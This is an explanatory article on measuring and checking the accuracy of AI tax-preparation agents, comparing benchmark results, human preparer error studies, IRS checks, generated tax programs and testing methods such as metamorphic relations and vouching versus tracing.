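TaxCalcBench, published in July 2025, tests only calculation. Bock and colleagues gave each model all the facts for 51 invented taxpayers, already labelled, and short instructions for each line of Form 1040. The models didn't have to read documents or ask for missing facts. The table gives each model's best result in each column, so a model's results sometimes come from different settings.

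| Model | Returns exactly right | Returns with every line within $5 | Lines exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 41% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% | 77% |

Letting the models reason more before answering helped some much more than others. Claude Opus 4's share of correct returns rose from 8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 27% at its best, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed between 28% and 32% at every setting.

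Much of the difference between the exact and lenient scores comes from the $3 error in the head-of-household example. Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax of $2,789 by taking 10% of the first $16,550 of taxable income and 12% of the remaining $9,450. People usually explain tax brackets this way, but the IRS requires anyone with taxable income below $100,000 to look up the tax in its Tax Table. The table has one row for every $50 of income. For a head of household with taxable income of at least $26,000 but less than $26,050, it lists $2,792. This is the tax on the middle of that range, $26,025, and the extra $25 taxed at 12% adds the missing $3.

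Bock and colleagues found this error in 15% to 20% of the test cases. But even the best model had a line that was off by more than $5 in nearly half its returns. The models often failed on credits with complicated eligibility rules, such as the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports people with low earnings.

These four models are now more than a year old. Han and colleagues report that the strongest 2026 models got 38% to 40% of an updated set of these returns exactly right on their own, and 48% to 66% with web search. In the same report, programs built from the tax rules got up to 100% exactly right.

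### TaxLab: finding missing facts

An agent that prepares a real return also has to notice what the client has left out. DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests this on the lab's 55 cases for tax year 2025. The agent receives some of the taxpayer's facts, IRS guidance, an empty tax-return workbook and tools for editing it. To get the remaining facts, it must question a simulated taxpayer who answers only what it asks. Each case has a 30-minute limit.

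DAPLab's answer key comes from 3,142 coded rules covering 63 tax issues. Each rule fills one field and cites an official source, and a CPA checked every rule against its source. The CPA also chose "anchor fields", the entries that DAPLab uses for scoring. DAPLab tested nine models and reports three measures:

| Measure | What has to match the answer key | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Final Return Accuracy | The final outcome on Form 1040 | 81.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
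| Compliance Field Accuracy | Each anchor field, counted separately | 91.9% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Perfect Filing Accuracy | Every anchor field in the case | 64.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Even the best agent got at least one anchor field wrong in more than a third of cases, since no model completed more than 64.0% perfectly. Some cases with these errors still had the correct outcome. In the table, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right outcome in 81.8% of cases, so in at least 17.8% of cases it had the right outcome but a wrong anchor field.

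In an example from TaxCalcBench, a taxpayer had $1,222 of interest and had paid a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the penalty from the interest and reported $10 of interest. The penalty belongs on Schedule 1 as a separate deduction. An agent that makes this mistake can still calculate the right tax if it doesn't deduct the penalty again on Schedule 1, but the interest on the return won't match the amount the bank reported to the IRS.

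The stronger models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few parts of the law. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, made errors on the medical and dental expense deduction at 5.2 times its average rate. Access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's Perfect Filing Accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, so some failures came from not having the right rule. Developers can use these figures to decide which areas to investigate, but can't determine from them whether a return failed because the agent never asked for a fact or because it knew the fact and misapplied the law.

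TaxLab is the most realistic of these tests for individual returns, but 64% is not an estimate of how many real returns an agent would get right. DAPLab chose the cases to cover many tax issues, so unusual situations are probably more common in the test than in an accounting firm's work. With only 55 cases, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, even for a random sample. The agents also had to complete the workbook themselves, while commercial products pass the calculation to a tax engine. The paper is still under review, and DAPLab has not yet released the cases.

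### Tax Agent Bench: partly right answers

*Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, shows the same gap between partial and complete success in more specialised work. For this benchmark, Vals AI, a company that tests language models, gave agents 193 research questions, mostly about corporate tax. The agents could search the web, look up laws, read documents and use a calculator. They gave written answers, so the benchmark tests tax research and does not directly measure return preparation.

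Tax professionals wrote a list of checks for each question, 23.6 on average, and gave each check a weight from 1 to 3. They also marked about 40% of the checks as essential. An answer earns a share of the weighted points but scores zero if it fails an essential check. Vals AI then adjusts the score for citations:

task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of citations that lead to a real, authoritative source)

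An answer with 90% of the points and no bad citations scores 90%. If half its citations are bad, it scores 76.5%.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 77.64%, but only 49.22% of its answers passed every check. Across all 18 models, the two measures differed by 26 to 43 percentage points. Many of these failures were omissions. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers and passed every check on 20.7% of questions, and Vals AI thinks the model more often left out required points than got them wrong. A missing disclosure form can matter as much as a wrong figure, though a client might regard some of those answers as merely incomplete.

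The best score for calculations was 87.97%, compared with 73.18% for forms and filings. The second category includes working out what a company must file and producing memos or completed forms. This fits the argument that models do best where the result is easy to check. But corporate returns differ greatly from a Form 1040, so the 15-point gap may not hold for individual returns.

Different models can also make the same mistake. On one public question about state tax credits, 11 of the 18 models scored zero because they missed the same essential point about how New York treats a partner who receives credits from several businesses. A firm that used several models and accepted the majority's answer could still have made this error.

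Another language model, GPT 5.4, marked all the answers. TaxCalcBench can compare a number with its key exactly, but here the judge has to decide whether a passage makes the required point. Under a strict measure, where an answer must pass every check, a single mistake by the judge can change the result, as can one by the agent. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of valid points, independently, a correct answer with 24 checks would have a 79% chance of passing them all. If it wrongly passed missing points, it would let incomplete answers through.

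Results from an older test are a reason for some caution about this kind of marking. Vals AI's *TaxEval* asks more than 1,200 tax questions and also uses a model as the judge. Vals AI has retired it because scores stopped improving, although the best is only 80.38%. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.53%, and the much newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75.96%. Such a small gain may mean that the remaining questions are exceptionally hard, but faults in the questions, the answer key or the judging are also a likely explanation.

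### Errors in products and in dollars

None of these tests measures the error rate of a tax agent that accounting firms actually use. A product may do better than the model inside it, because a tax engine does the calculation and a person reviews the draft, or worse, because clients supply blurred scans and incomplete files. Records of practitioners' corrections, such as Tax AI's, don't give the full error rate either, because they leave out the errors that practitioners missed.

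Companies could measure errors in real use by having people recheck a random sample of finished work. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a report by the maker of an AI phone agent for healthcare, describes a check of every form field in a random 2.5% of real calls. Reviewers corrected 0.117% of fields in one period in late 2025 and 0.17% in another. Between 0.44% and 0.58% of calls needed at least one correction. These are the company's own figures, and most answers given over the phone are simpler than a tax file. In 60% of the calls with errors, the problem came from speech recognition or other software around the model, which a test of the model alone would miss.

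The AI tests also report how many returns are wrong, but not by how many dollars. In the head-of-household example, using tax brackets makes the tax $3 too low. If the taxpayer should have filed as single, the correct tax before credits is $3,767, so choosing head of household makes the tax $975 too low. A strict score counts each return as one failure. The lenient score distinguishes them but would treat errors of $10 and $10,000 alike.

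For an accounting firm, the most informative report would give the share of returns with any error, the share with an error above some amount, and the average dollar difference. Studies of human preparers come closer to this than the AI tests do.

### Error rates of human preparers

In 2014, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sent undercover staff posing as a waitress or a mechanic to have tax returns prepared at 19 offices in one metropolitan area (*Paid Tax Return Preparers*, 2014). GAO worked out the correct returns with help from tax experts and told its investigators how to answer questions, so that every preparer could obtain the same facts. Only two of the 19 preparers calculated what GAO counted as the correct refund.

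| Difference from the correct refund | Returns |
|---|---|
| $0 or $1 | 2 |
| $17 to $100 (one of them too low) | 6 |
| $654 too high | 4 |
| $2,677 to $3,718 too high | 7 |

The median refund was $654 too high. Most of the errors concerned facts and eligibility rather than arithmetic. Twelve preparers left out income that does not appear on a W-2, such as cash tips, and three of the ten who worked on the relevant scenario claimed the EITC for a child who did not qualify.

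An earlier test by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) had somewhat better results. In 2008, its auditors paid for 28 returns from preparers without professional credentials, at chains and small independent offices. Eleven returns (39%) had the correct tax or refund. The Tax Adviser's *TIGTA Test Uncovers Significant Errors in Returns Prepared by Unenrolled, Unlicensed Preparers* adds that five of the 17 wrong returns were off by less than $200. The errors in the other 12 ranged from almost $5,000 too much tax to almost $6,000 too little. TIGTA attributed 11 of the wrong returns to human error or misreading of the law and considered the misstatements in the other six wilful or reckless.

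More recent evidence points to similar problems but gives no overall error rate. In the 2025 filing season, the non-profit Center for Taxpayer Rights sent mystery shoppers to preparers in six states. The Tax Adviser's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* reports that these preparers often failed to ask about the taxpayer's household and income, and that some invented business deductions. MY-CPE's *Mystery shoppers expose a bigger problem in tax preparation*, an article from a training company, reports a sample of 53 preparers and errors in every return for one simple household scenario.

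GAO estimated from samples of IRS-audited returns for tax years 2006 to 2009 that 60% of returns by paid preparers needed a change to the tax or refund, compared with 50% of self-prepared returns. This difference doesn't establish that hiring a preparer makes errors more likely, because people with complicated returns hire preparers more often. An audit may also uncover income that the client never mentioned, which is an error in the return but not necessarily the preparer's fault.

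GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) reports that 57% of individual taxpayers, more than 85 million people, used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024. However, GAO still cites the 2006–2009 audits and its own undercover visits for error rates, according to TheTaxBook's *GAO Report on Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026).

Comparing GAO's two correct refunds out of 19 with Claude Fable 5.1's 81.8% on TaxLab would be misleading, even though both measure the outcome of the return. GAO tested two scenarios that included cash income and questionable credits, while TaxLab's cases cover 63 tax issues. GAO also visited only chains with at least ten offices, and TIGTA visited only uncredentialed preparers, so neither result describes CPAs. Some of the human errors were also deliberate, which is a different problem from a model misunderstanding a rule.

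The human studies show that returns prepared by paid professionals aren't normally free of errors. They also suggest that in a fair comparison, agents and credentialed preparers would need the same client files, the same chance to ask questions and the same tax software, and researchers would have to record the dollar size of every error. Without such a test, an accounting firm can't tell from the published figures whether an agent makes more errors than its own staff.

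## Checking the calculation against the rules

An accounting firm that cannot rely on published error rates has to check the actual returns, and the calculation is the easiest part to check. Most tax rules are public and explicit, so software can reapply them to the agent's entries and compare the results. This can reveal a misapplied rule, but only if the checking software implements that rule correctly. Wrong or missing entries will go undetected because both calculations use the same entries.

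### What the IRS tests before accepting a return

The IRS runs two kinds of tests on every electronic return, according to Thomson Reuters. Schema validation checks the format. The IRS accepts only XML files, and a federal return must conform to a valid version of the schema, which is a published description of what the file may contain and how to arrange it. Business rules check the content, mostly for missing information and entries that don't match. For example, one rule for corporate returns requires the total assets on the first page to equal the total on the balance sheet.

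Other business rules compare the return with IRS records. A taxpayer who signs electronically may have to confirm their identity with last year's adjusted gross income (total income less certain deductions). Thomson Reuters explains that the IRS rejects the return if this figure doesn't match last year's return. TaxSlayer's *Top 10 rejects for 2023 Individual Tax Returns* includes two more examples. The IRS rejects a return if it has already accepted one for the same year with the same Social Security number. It also rejects a return without Form 8962, which is for the Premium Tax Credit, if its database indicates that the taxpayer has to include it.

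The Form 8962 rule can expose an omission by the agent, because the IRS has information from outside the return. Many other rejections have nothing to do with the tax. Thomson Reuters' *Tips for troubleshooting modernized e-file (MeF) rejections* explains that a "database validation error" on its own points to a mismatch with IRS records, such as a different name, rather than a calculation error. Even a correct return is rejected if somebody else has already filed with the taxpayer's Social Security number, and the taxpayer then has to file on paper.

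All four errors in the head-of-household example, including the $2,789 on the tax line, could get past these tests. The misread wage agrees with every total based on it, and the missing W-2 leaves no gap on the form. An unjustified head-of-household claim passes if the return names a child and the other entries are consistent with it.

### What the IRS corrects afterwards

The IRS can still correct a return after accepting it. If it believes that a taxpayer owes more, it normally has to send a notice of deficiency, which gives the taxpayer 90 days to take the dispute to the Tax Court before paying. But the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, explains that the agency can skip this step for "mathematical and clerical" errors and charge the extra tax immediately. The statute, GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 6213*, defines these errors more broadly than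 the name suggests. They include:

- mistakes in addition, subtraction, multiplication or division
- incorrect use of an IRS table, if other information on the return makes the mistake apparent
- an entry that is inconsistent with another entry
- missing information that the return needs to support an entry
- a deduction or credit above a fixed legal limit
- a missing or incorrect identification number for a child, where a credit requires one

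The $3 error seems to fit the rule about tables. The return shows the filing status and taxable income, which determine the correct row of the Tax Table, so the IRS could replace $2,789 with $2,792. The misread wage and the missing W-2 are not on the list, because nothing on the return contradicts them.

One provision of the statute lets the IRS partly check the facts about a family. The IRS can treat an EITC claim as a mathematical error if a federal registry of child-support orders lists the claimant as the parent without custody. If the child in the example lived mostly with the other parent, the IRS might use this rule to remove an EITC claim. The rule applies only to that credit, so the wrong filing status could remain on the return.

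A taxpayer who disagrees with a correction has 60 days to ask the IRS to cancel the charge. The IRS must then cancel it, and can reimpose the tax only through the normal procedure. Many corrections are mistaken or unnecessary. A 2011 study by the Taxpayer Advocate Service found that the IRS reversed 55% of its corrections involving dependants' identification numbers. In 56% of those reversals, the IRS could have found the right answer in its own data. A correction notice, like acceptance of the return, is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent made a mistake.

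### Recalculating the return in a tax engine

A tax engine applies far more rules than the filing system, because it has to calculate every line. Someone with a complete return from a chatbot can enter the same facts into an engine and compare the two results. For the head-of-household return, the engine looks up $2,792, which reveals the $3 error. If several lines differ, the earliest is the best place to start, because an error there may have caused the other differences.

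The comparison misses the other three errors in the example, because they are in the entries. The engine may warn that a head of household needs a qualifying child or other dependant, but the warning will not appear if the agent has entered a child's details.

Most commercial tax agents use an engine, and running it again on the same entries would only repeat the first calculation. An independent check would need a second engine from another developer. Few accounting firms would run a second engine for every return, so in practice most trust that their own is right.

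That trust is usually reasonable, but engines have faults. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) describes a National Taxpayer Advocate study of free tax programs for tax year 2005. The study used four invented taxpayers, some of whom qualified for special relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina. Several programs had no question about it, so these taxpayers would have lost the benefit even if every sum was correct.

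### Turning the tax rules into programs

A second engine would be easier to obtain if language models could write one. Building an engine by hand is expensive. Han and colleagues cite a cost of $16 million and more than two years for Direct File, the IRS's free filing service. Their own system, Law and Order, generates a program from the tax forms and their official instructions. It works in six steps:

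1. A conventional program extracts each cell (a line or box on the form) and its description from the PDF.
2. For each cell that requires a calculation, the system creates an empty function, a small piece of code with defined inputs and one result.
3. A language model reads the instructions and writes the calculation for each function.
4. The system runs the program on a few returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax engine written by people, and compares every cell with the known result.
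5. If a cell disagrees, the model rewrites the function for that cell. The system then runs the returns again, and continues for up to 20 rounds or until every cell matches.
6. Han and colleagues freeze the program and test it once on the TaxCalcBench returns, which played no part in writing or repairing it.

Comparing returns cell by cell makes repairs easier. Suppose the model writes a function for line 16 that applies the percentage rates instead of the Tax Table. On a return like the example, lines 1a to 15 would match, but line 16 would show $2,789 where the known return has $2,792. The model then has to rewrite only one function. If the system compared only refunds, it would find a $3 difference but not its source.

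One of the generated functions limits the deduction for state and local taxes in tax year 2025. The limit starts at $40,000 and falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never goes below $10,000. For incomes above $500,000, this gives:

limit = the larger of $10,000 and $40,000 − 0.30 × (income − $500,000)

With an income of $550,000, the limit is $25,000. Another branch of the same function halves all the dollar amounts for married people who file separately. Each function corresponds to one cell, so a tax specialist can check the function against the official instruction.

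#### Results for tax year 2025

Han and colleagues compared these programs with models that filled in the returns themselves. They also tried two simpler ways of producing a program. In direct translation, the model writes the program once, without repair. In self-debugging, the model revises the program after seeing the results of running it, but the system doesn't direct the model to a particular cell. The table gives the share of returns with every checked line exactly right.

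| Model | No program | No program, with web search | Direct translation | Self-debugging | Law and Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

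For most of these models, a tested and repaired program did much better than the model alone. The evidence for Law and Order's method of repair is weaker. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt got 95% of returns right, so it needed little repair. Self-debugging beat Law and Order with both Claude models and Kimi K3, and the two methods tied with two other models. Han and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may have had more training in repairing whole programs.

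Law and Order had a large advantage only with GPT-5.5, and that advantage reversed for tax year 2024. On the 2024 returns, GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% with self-debugging and 35.3% with Law and Order, because of the faulty refund rule for line 35a. GPT-6 Astra's unrepaired program got every 2024 return right, but self-debugging lowered its score to 86.3%. Establishing which method is better would take many more runs because the scores swing so widely.

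Judging by the percentages, the columns also seem to be based on different numbers of returns. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, and their 2024 scores fit that number (35.3% is 18 of 51). For 2025, however, every score without a program is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50 returns, and every score with a program is a multiple of 2.5%, which fits 40.

This could exaggerate the programs' advantage, but probably doesn't account for all of it. GPT-6 Astra's 66% with web search would be 33 correct returns out of 50. If the programs were tested on 40 of those returns, and GPT-6 Astra had got the other ten all wrong, it would have scored 82.5% on the 40. Its programs would still be ahead at 95% to 100%, but by much less than in the table.

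#### What a perfect score leaves untested

A program can pass every test and still contain errors, because the tests may never run the faulty part. For tax year 2024, the returns used for repair ran 94.6% of the cells but only 44.0% of the branches, the alternative paths within the code. The final test returns ran 73.1% of the branches. If no test return has a married couple filing separately with large state taxes, for example, that branch of the deduction limit goes untested.

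Han and colleagues looked for hidden errors of this kind by checking 50 random cells from programs by Claude Opus 5.5. For each cell, an AI coding tool tried to prove that its function always gives the same result as a reference version, or to find a case where the two differ. It proved 43 equivalent. Of the other seven, six were errors in Claude's code. On a Virginia form, for instance, the function looked for the spouse's date of birth under a slightly wrong label, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older.

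The seventh disagreement came from an error in the reference version, which used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000. The repair method can copy such errors into the generated program, making it less independent than a second engine should be. The system keeps repairing a program until it matches the known returns or runs out of rounds, so if OpenTaxSolver made a mistake in one of those returns, the model has to reproduce that mistake to succeed.

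On the worked example, a correct program of this kind catches only the $3 error, as a tax engine does.

### Declining doubtful cases and pricing the errors

The programs in Law and Order always return a result, even if the model has misunderstood the rule. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) studies systems that can decline a case and refer it to a tax professional. It uses SARA, a set of invented legal cases based on nine sections of the federal tax code. SARA's designers edited the sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous. They also translated the law and the cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, which gave them an answer key.

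Jurayj and colleagues tested three approaches on the 100 cases that ask for an amount of tax:

- **Direct:** the model reads the law and the case and calculates the tax itself.
- **Translated law:** the model translates both the law and the facts into Prolog, and a Prolog engine does the calculation.
- **Expert-written law:** the engine uses the human translation of the law. The model translates only the facts, with five similar cases as examples.

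With Prolog, the system declines a case if the program fails to run, produces an unusable result or takes longer than ten seconds. In a stricter version, the system makes two separate attempts and declines unless both give the same answer. This is better at catching random errors than at catching a consistent misreading of the law, which could produce the same wrong answer twice.

#### What a wrong answer costs

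Each declined case has a price, and so do most errors. Jurayj and colleagues estimate the average cost per case under these rules:

- If the calculated tax is too high, the cost is the amount overpaid.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the correct tax, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- If the system declines the case, the cost is $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing.
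- Otherwise the cost is zero.

They call the average a break-even price because a company that promised to cover these costs would have to charge at least this much. The price excludes the cost of running the model, which was under $1 a question.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
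| o3, translated law | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, expert-written law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, expert-written law, two attempts | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, expert-written law | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, direct and expert-written law must agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

The number of errors was a poor guide to their cost. With the expert-written law, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 made almost the same number of errors, but GPT-4.1's average cost, $247.99, was nearly 16 times as high. A few very expensive mistakes can account for this gap in a set of 100 cases. The 90% margin of error for GPT-4.1's average is about $342 either way, so another set of cases could produce a very different figure.

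The system with the fewest errors was not the cheapest. When GPT-5 had to give the same answer twice, its wrong answers fell from nine to six, but its average cost rose from $15.78 to $29.28. The increase came from declined cases, which cost $270 each and rose from five to ten out of 100, adding $27 to the average instead of $13.50. Wrong answers added $2.28 in both versions. (Jurayj and colleagues' text gives $15.78 as the cost with two attempts, but this arithmetic supports their table, which lists it for one.) GPT-4.1 made no errors when its direct calculation had to match its program, but it declined more than half the cases.

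The pricing rules are lenient about understated tax. In the head-of-household example, the misread digit would cost $6, the amount overpaid, while the wrong filing status would cost nothing, even though it makes the tax $975 too low. Jurayj and colleagues assume that smaller errors don't lead to a negligence penalty, and they leave out interest and the stress of an IRS review. An accounting firm that cares about correct returns would have to assign a higher cost to understatements, and could then find the second attempt worth paying for.

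A program containing the legal definition of head of household could derive the filing status from the facts, rather than reading it from a ticked box as a form-based program does. If the file correctly records that the child lived mostly with the other parent, the program could show that the agent chose the wrong status. It would also need the Tax Table. But SARA's simplified law avoids the ambiguities that make some real cases difficult, and the best results depended on experts translating the law by hand.

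### Testing without an answer key

A metamorphic test compares the results for two related cases when neither correct result is known. Testers can use it to look for faults in a tax engine, or in a program that an AI model has written, without first preparing the correct returns. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues express each test as a relation between two taxpayers.

Let F(x) be the refund that the software calculates for taxpayer x, with a negative number if x owes money. Write x ≡<sub>blind</sub> y if x and y have identical entries except for blindness. Blind taxpayers get a larger standard deduction, so for every pair of taxpayers:

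if x ≡<sub>blind</sub> y, and x is blind and y is not, then F(x) ≥ F(y)

Take the head of household from the worked example as y, and let x be an otherwise identical taxpayer who is blind. For 2024, x's standard deduction is $1,950 higher:

| | y (not blind) | x (blind) |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $47,900 | $47,900 |
| Standard deduction | $21,900 | $23,850 |
| Taxable income | $26,000 | $24,050 |
| Tax before credits | $2,792 | $2,558 |

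The blind taxpayer pays $234 less than the other taxpayer, so the software passes. If it had charged the blind taxpayer more, the tester would know that at least one of the two results was wrong without knowing either correct amount.

Software that ignores blindness also passes, because F(x) then equals F(y). A stricter relation, F(x) > F(y), would catch this fault but could raise false alarms, because two taxpayers with very low incomes may both owe nothing even though one gets the extra deduction.

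#### Faults in an open-source tax engine

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 relations for tax year 2020 and adapted them to test four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver. The relations covered age and blindness, itemised deductions and three kinds of credit. For each relation, their tool spent 15 minutes generating random pairs of taxpayers, often tens of thousands, and recorded any violation of more than $1.

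One relation covered the income limit for the earned income tax credit (EITC). In 2020, a married couple filing jointly could not receive the credit if their adjusted gross income was above $56,844. Two couples above that limit should therefore get the same refund if the only difference between them is that one enters an amount for the credit. The 2018 and 2019 versions of OpenTaxSolver passed this test, but the 2020 version failed it for every pair because it didn't check the income limit. An agent that entered the credit by mistake would have received the wrong refund from the 2020 version, and recalculating the return in the same engine would have given the same wrong refund.

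The tests also found faults when refunds were close to zero, and in unusual cases after an update let users choose an option themselves. The researchers then used a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, to describe when each fault occurred.

Passing the tests is less conclusive than failing them. The tool accepts a starting case after 90 related cases in a row have passed. If only 95% of related cases would pass, a run of 90 would happen about 1% of the time (0.95^90), so we can be fairly confident that the true share is higher. Up to 5% of related cases could still fail, and a rare combination of facts might be among them.

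#### Comparing rates of change

A relation that checks only the direction of a change misses many errors. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that taxes all income at 12%. Under the rates used in the paper, a single person with $20,000 of taxable income should pay $2,168, because the first $11,600 is taxed at only 10%. The faulty program charges $2,400, but it passes a test of whether tax rises with income because it still charges more on higher incomes.

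They therefore add higher-order relations, which compare rates of change across three or more cases. For 2021, single taxpayers paid 12% on taxable income just below $40,525 and 22% just above it. One test uses incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000:

- From $35,000 to $40,525, the tax should rise by 12% of the extra income.
- From $35,000 to $48,000, it should rise by an average of 17.75%, because part of the extra income falls into the higher bracket.

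The test requires the second rate to be higher than the first. The flat-tax program fails because both its rates are 12%. Another formula in the paper is also supposed to reject the flat tax, but it requires only that two rates differ by less than 12 percentage points. Under a flat tax the rates are equal, so the faulty program would pass.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues used these tests in a system of AI agents that writes tax software from IRS publications. One agent extracts the rules, others write and review the code, and a testing agent looks for violations and sends them back for repair. The hardest of their six tasks was calculating the tax on retirement distributions. For that task, the table shows the share of test cases that the worst of ten programs passed.

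| Model | No metamorphic tests | Tests of direction | Higher-order tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 86% | 93% |

Most of the improvement over a single model came from adding separate agents to extract the rules and review the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst program passed 14% of the cases when the model worked alone and 78% with these agents. Higher-order testing added another 15 points, but it increased the amount of text the models processed on this task about fourfold. These models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer errors for the tests to find. The researchers wrote the reference program that determined the right answers, and they acknowledge that it may contain mistakes.

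#### An error that passes every comparison

A test that checks only the direction of a change can miss an error in its size. Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, show AI-written code that appears to count the deduction for blindness twice. In the example above, this would reduce the blind taxpayer's tax by $468 instead of $234. The program would still pass the blindness test, because the blind taxpayer gets the larger refund. A tester could catch the error by checking for the correct reduction, but would first have to calculate it.

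Even a test of the exact change can miss the $3 error from the worked example. If taxable income rises from $26,000 to $27,000, the tax should rise by $120. An agent that wrongly uses percentage rates calculates $2,789 and then $2,909, also a rise of $120. To expose the error, the tester needs a relation based on how the Tax Table works. Taxable incomes of $26,000 and $26,040 fall in the same row, so the tax should be the same, but the percentage method gives $2,789 and $2,794.

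An error that affects everyone equally passes all comparisons of this kind. Suppose a program adds $100 to every refund, so that it calculates G(x) = F(x) + 100, where F(x) is the correct refund. For any two taxpayers:

G(x) − G(y) = (F(x) + 100) − (F(y) + 100) = F(x) − F(y)

The $100 error cancels out, so every difference between taxpayers and every rate of change is correct. The program would satisfy all 16 of Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues' relations, and the higher-order ones too, while getting every refund wrong. A single return with a known answer would expose the error, so metamorphic tests work best alongside at least a few such returns.

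## Checking the entries against the source documents

A correctly calculated return can still be wrong because of its entries. The agent may have misread a figure, invented one, entered the same document twice or left a document out. To find these errors, someone has to compare the entries with the client's documents. Which errors they can find depends on whether they start from the entries or from the documents.

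Company auditors have long sorted errors by type. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, lists what an auditor should establish about a company's recorded transactions, and the list carries over well to a tax return:

| Category | What has to be true | Example of a tax error |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The event happened and concerns this taxpayer | An invented deduction |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | A W-2 that never reached the return |
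| Accuracy | The amount is right | A misread digit |
| Cut-off | The entry belongs to this period | Last year's W-2 in this year's return |
| Classification | The entry is in the right place | A correct figure on the wrong line |

### Vouching and tracing

Vouching means checking an entry against the document that supports it, and tracing means following a document to the entry it should produce. According to PastPaperHero, a site for accountancy students, vouching tests whether recorded events happened, while tracing tests whether the records omit anything.

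Neither check can replace the other. An auditor who selects items from the records will never select one that the records omit, according to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of US public companies. The auditor has to start from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales.

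Suppose that the client in the head-of-household example supplies three W-2s, with box 1 wages of $32,456, $15,444 and $4,000. The correct tax before credits is $3,272. The agent's draft contains three errors:

- It shows $15,494 for the second W-2.
- It deducts $800 of student loan interest, although the file has no document for it.
- It omits the third W-2, which is on the last page of a long scan.

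From these entries, the tax engine correctly calculates a tax of $2,702, which is $570 too low.

A reviewer who vouches the draft has to work from the individual entries in the tax software, because line 1a of Form 1040 shows only the total wages. The $32,456 entry matches its W-2, but the $15,494 entry doesn't. The $800 entry has no supporting document. It may still be genuine, since the client could have mentioned it on the phone, but the reviewer now knows to ask. This check misses the third W-2, because no entry corresponds to it.

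A reviewer who traces starts with the client's file instead and looks for the entry that matches each document. The reviewer finds that the third W-2 has no entry and that the entry for the second has the wrong amount. But no document in the file corresponds to the $800 deduction, so the reviewer may never look at it.

| Error | Effect on tax | Vouching | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | $6 too high | Finds it | Finds it |
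| Deduction with no document | $96 too low | Finds it | Misses it |
| W-2 left out | $480 too low | Misses it | Finds it |

Vouching is the more natural check for someone who already has the return open, but here it would miss the largest error.

A duplicate entry can pass both checks. If the client uploads a photo and a PDF of the same W-2 and the agent enters both, every entry matches a page and every page has an entry. The reviewer also has to compare the documents with each other, for example by looking for two W-2s with the same employer and identical amounts.

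### The W-2 that the client never supplied

Now suppose the client lost the third W-2 or forgot about the job. The reviewer corrects the misread digit and removes the unsupported deduction. Every entry now matches a document, and every document has a matching entry, but the tax is still $480 too low. As in the PCAOB's shipping example, the reviewer needs a source that includes the missing item, and here that source has to come from outside the file.

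Last year's return is usually the easiest document to get, because the firm often has it already. Thomson Reuters' Ready to Review, for instance, compares the figures for two years. If this year's return omits a part-time job that the client also had last year, the comparison should show the missing employer. It won't reveal an omitted new job, and it will falsely flag every job the client has left.

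**Questions to the client** can reveal a new job or cash income that nobody reported to the IRS. A client who forgot to mention a job once may forget again, so a specific question ("Did you work at the bakery again in 2024?") is likely to work better than a general one. Agents also have to ask the client questions in DAPLab's TaxLab.

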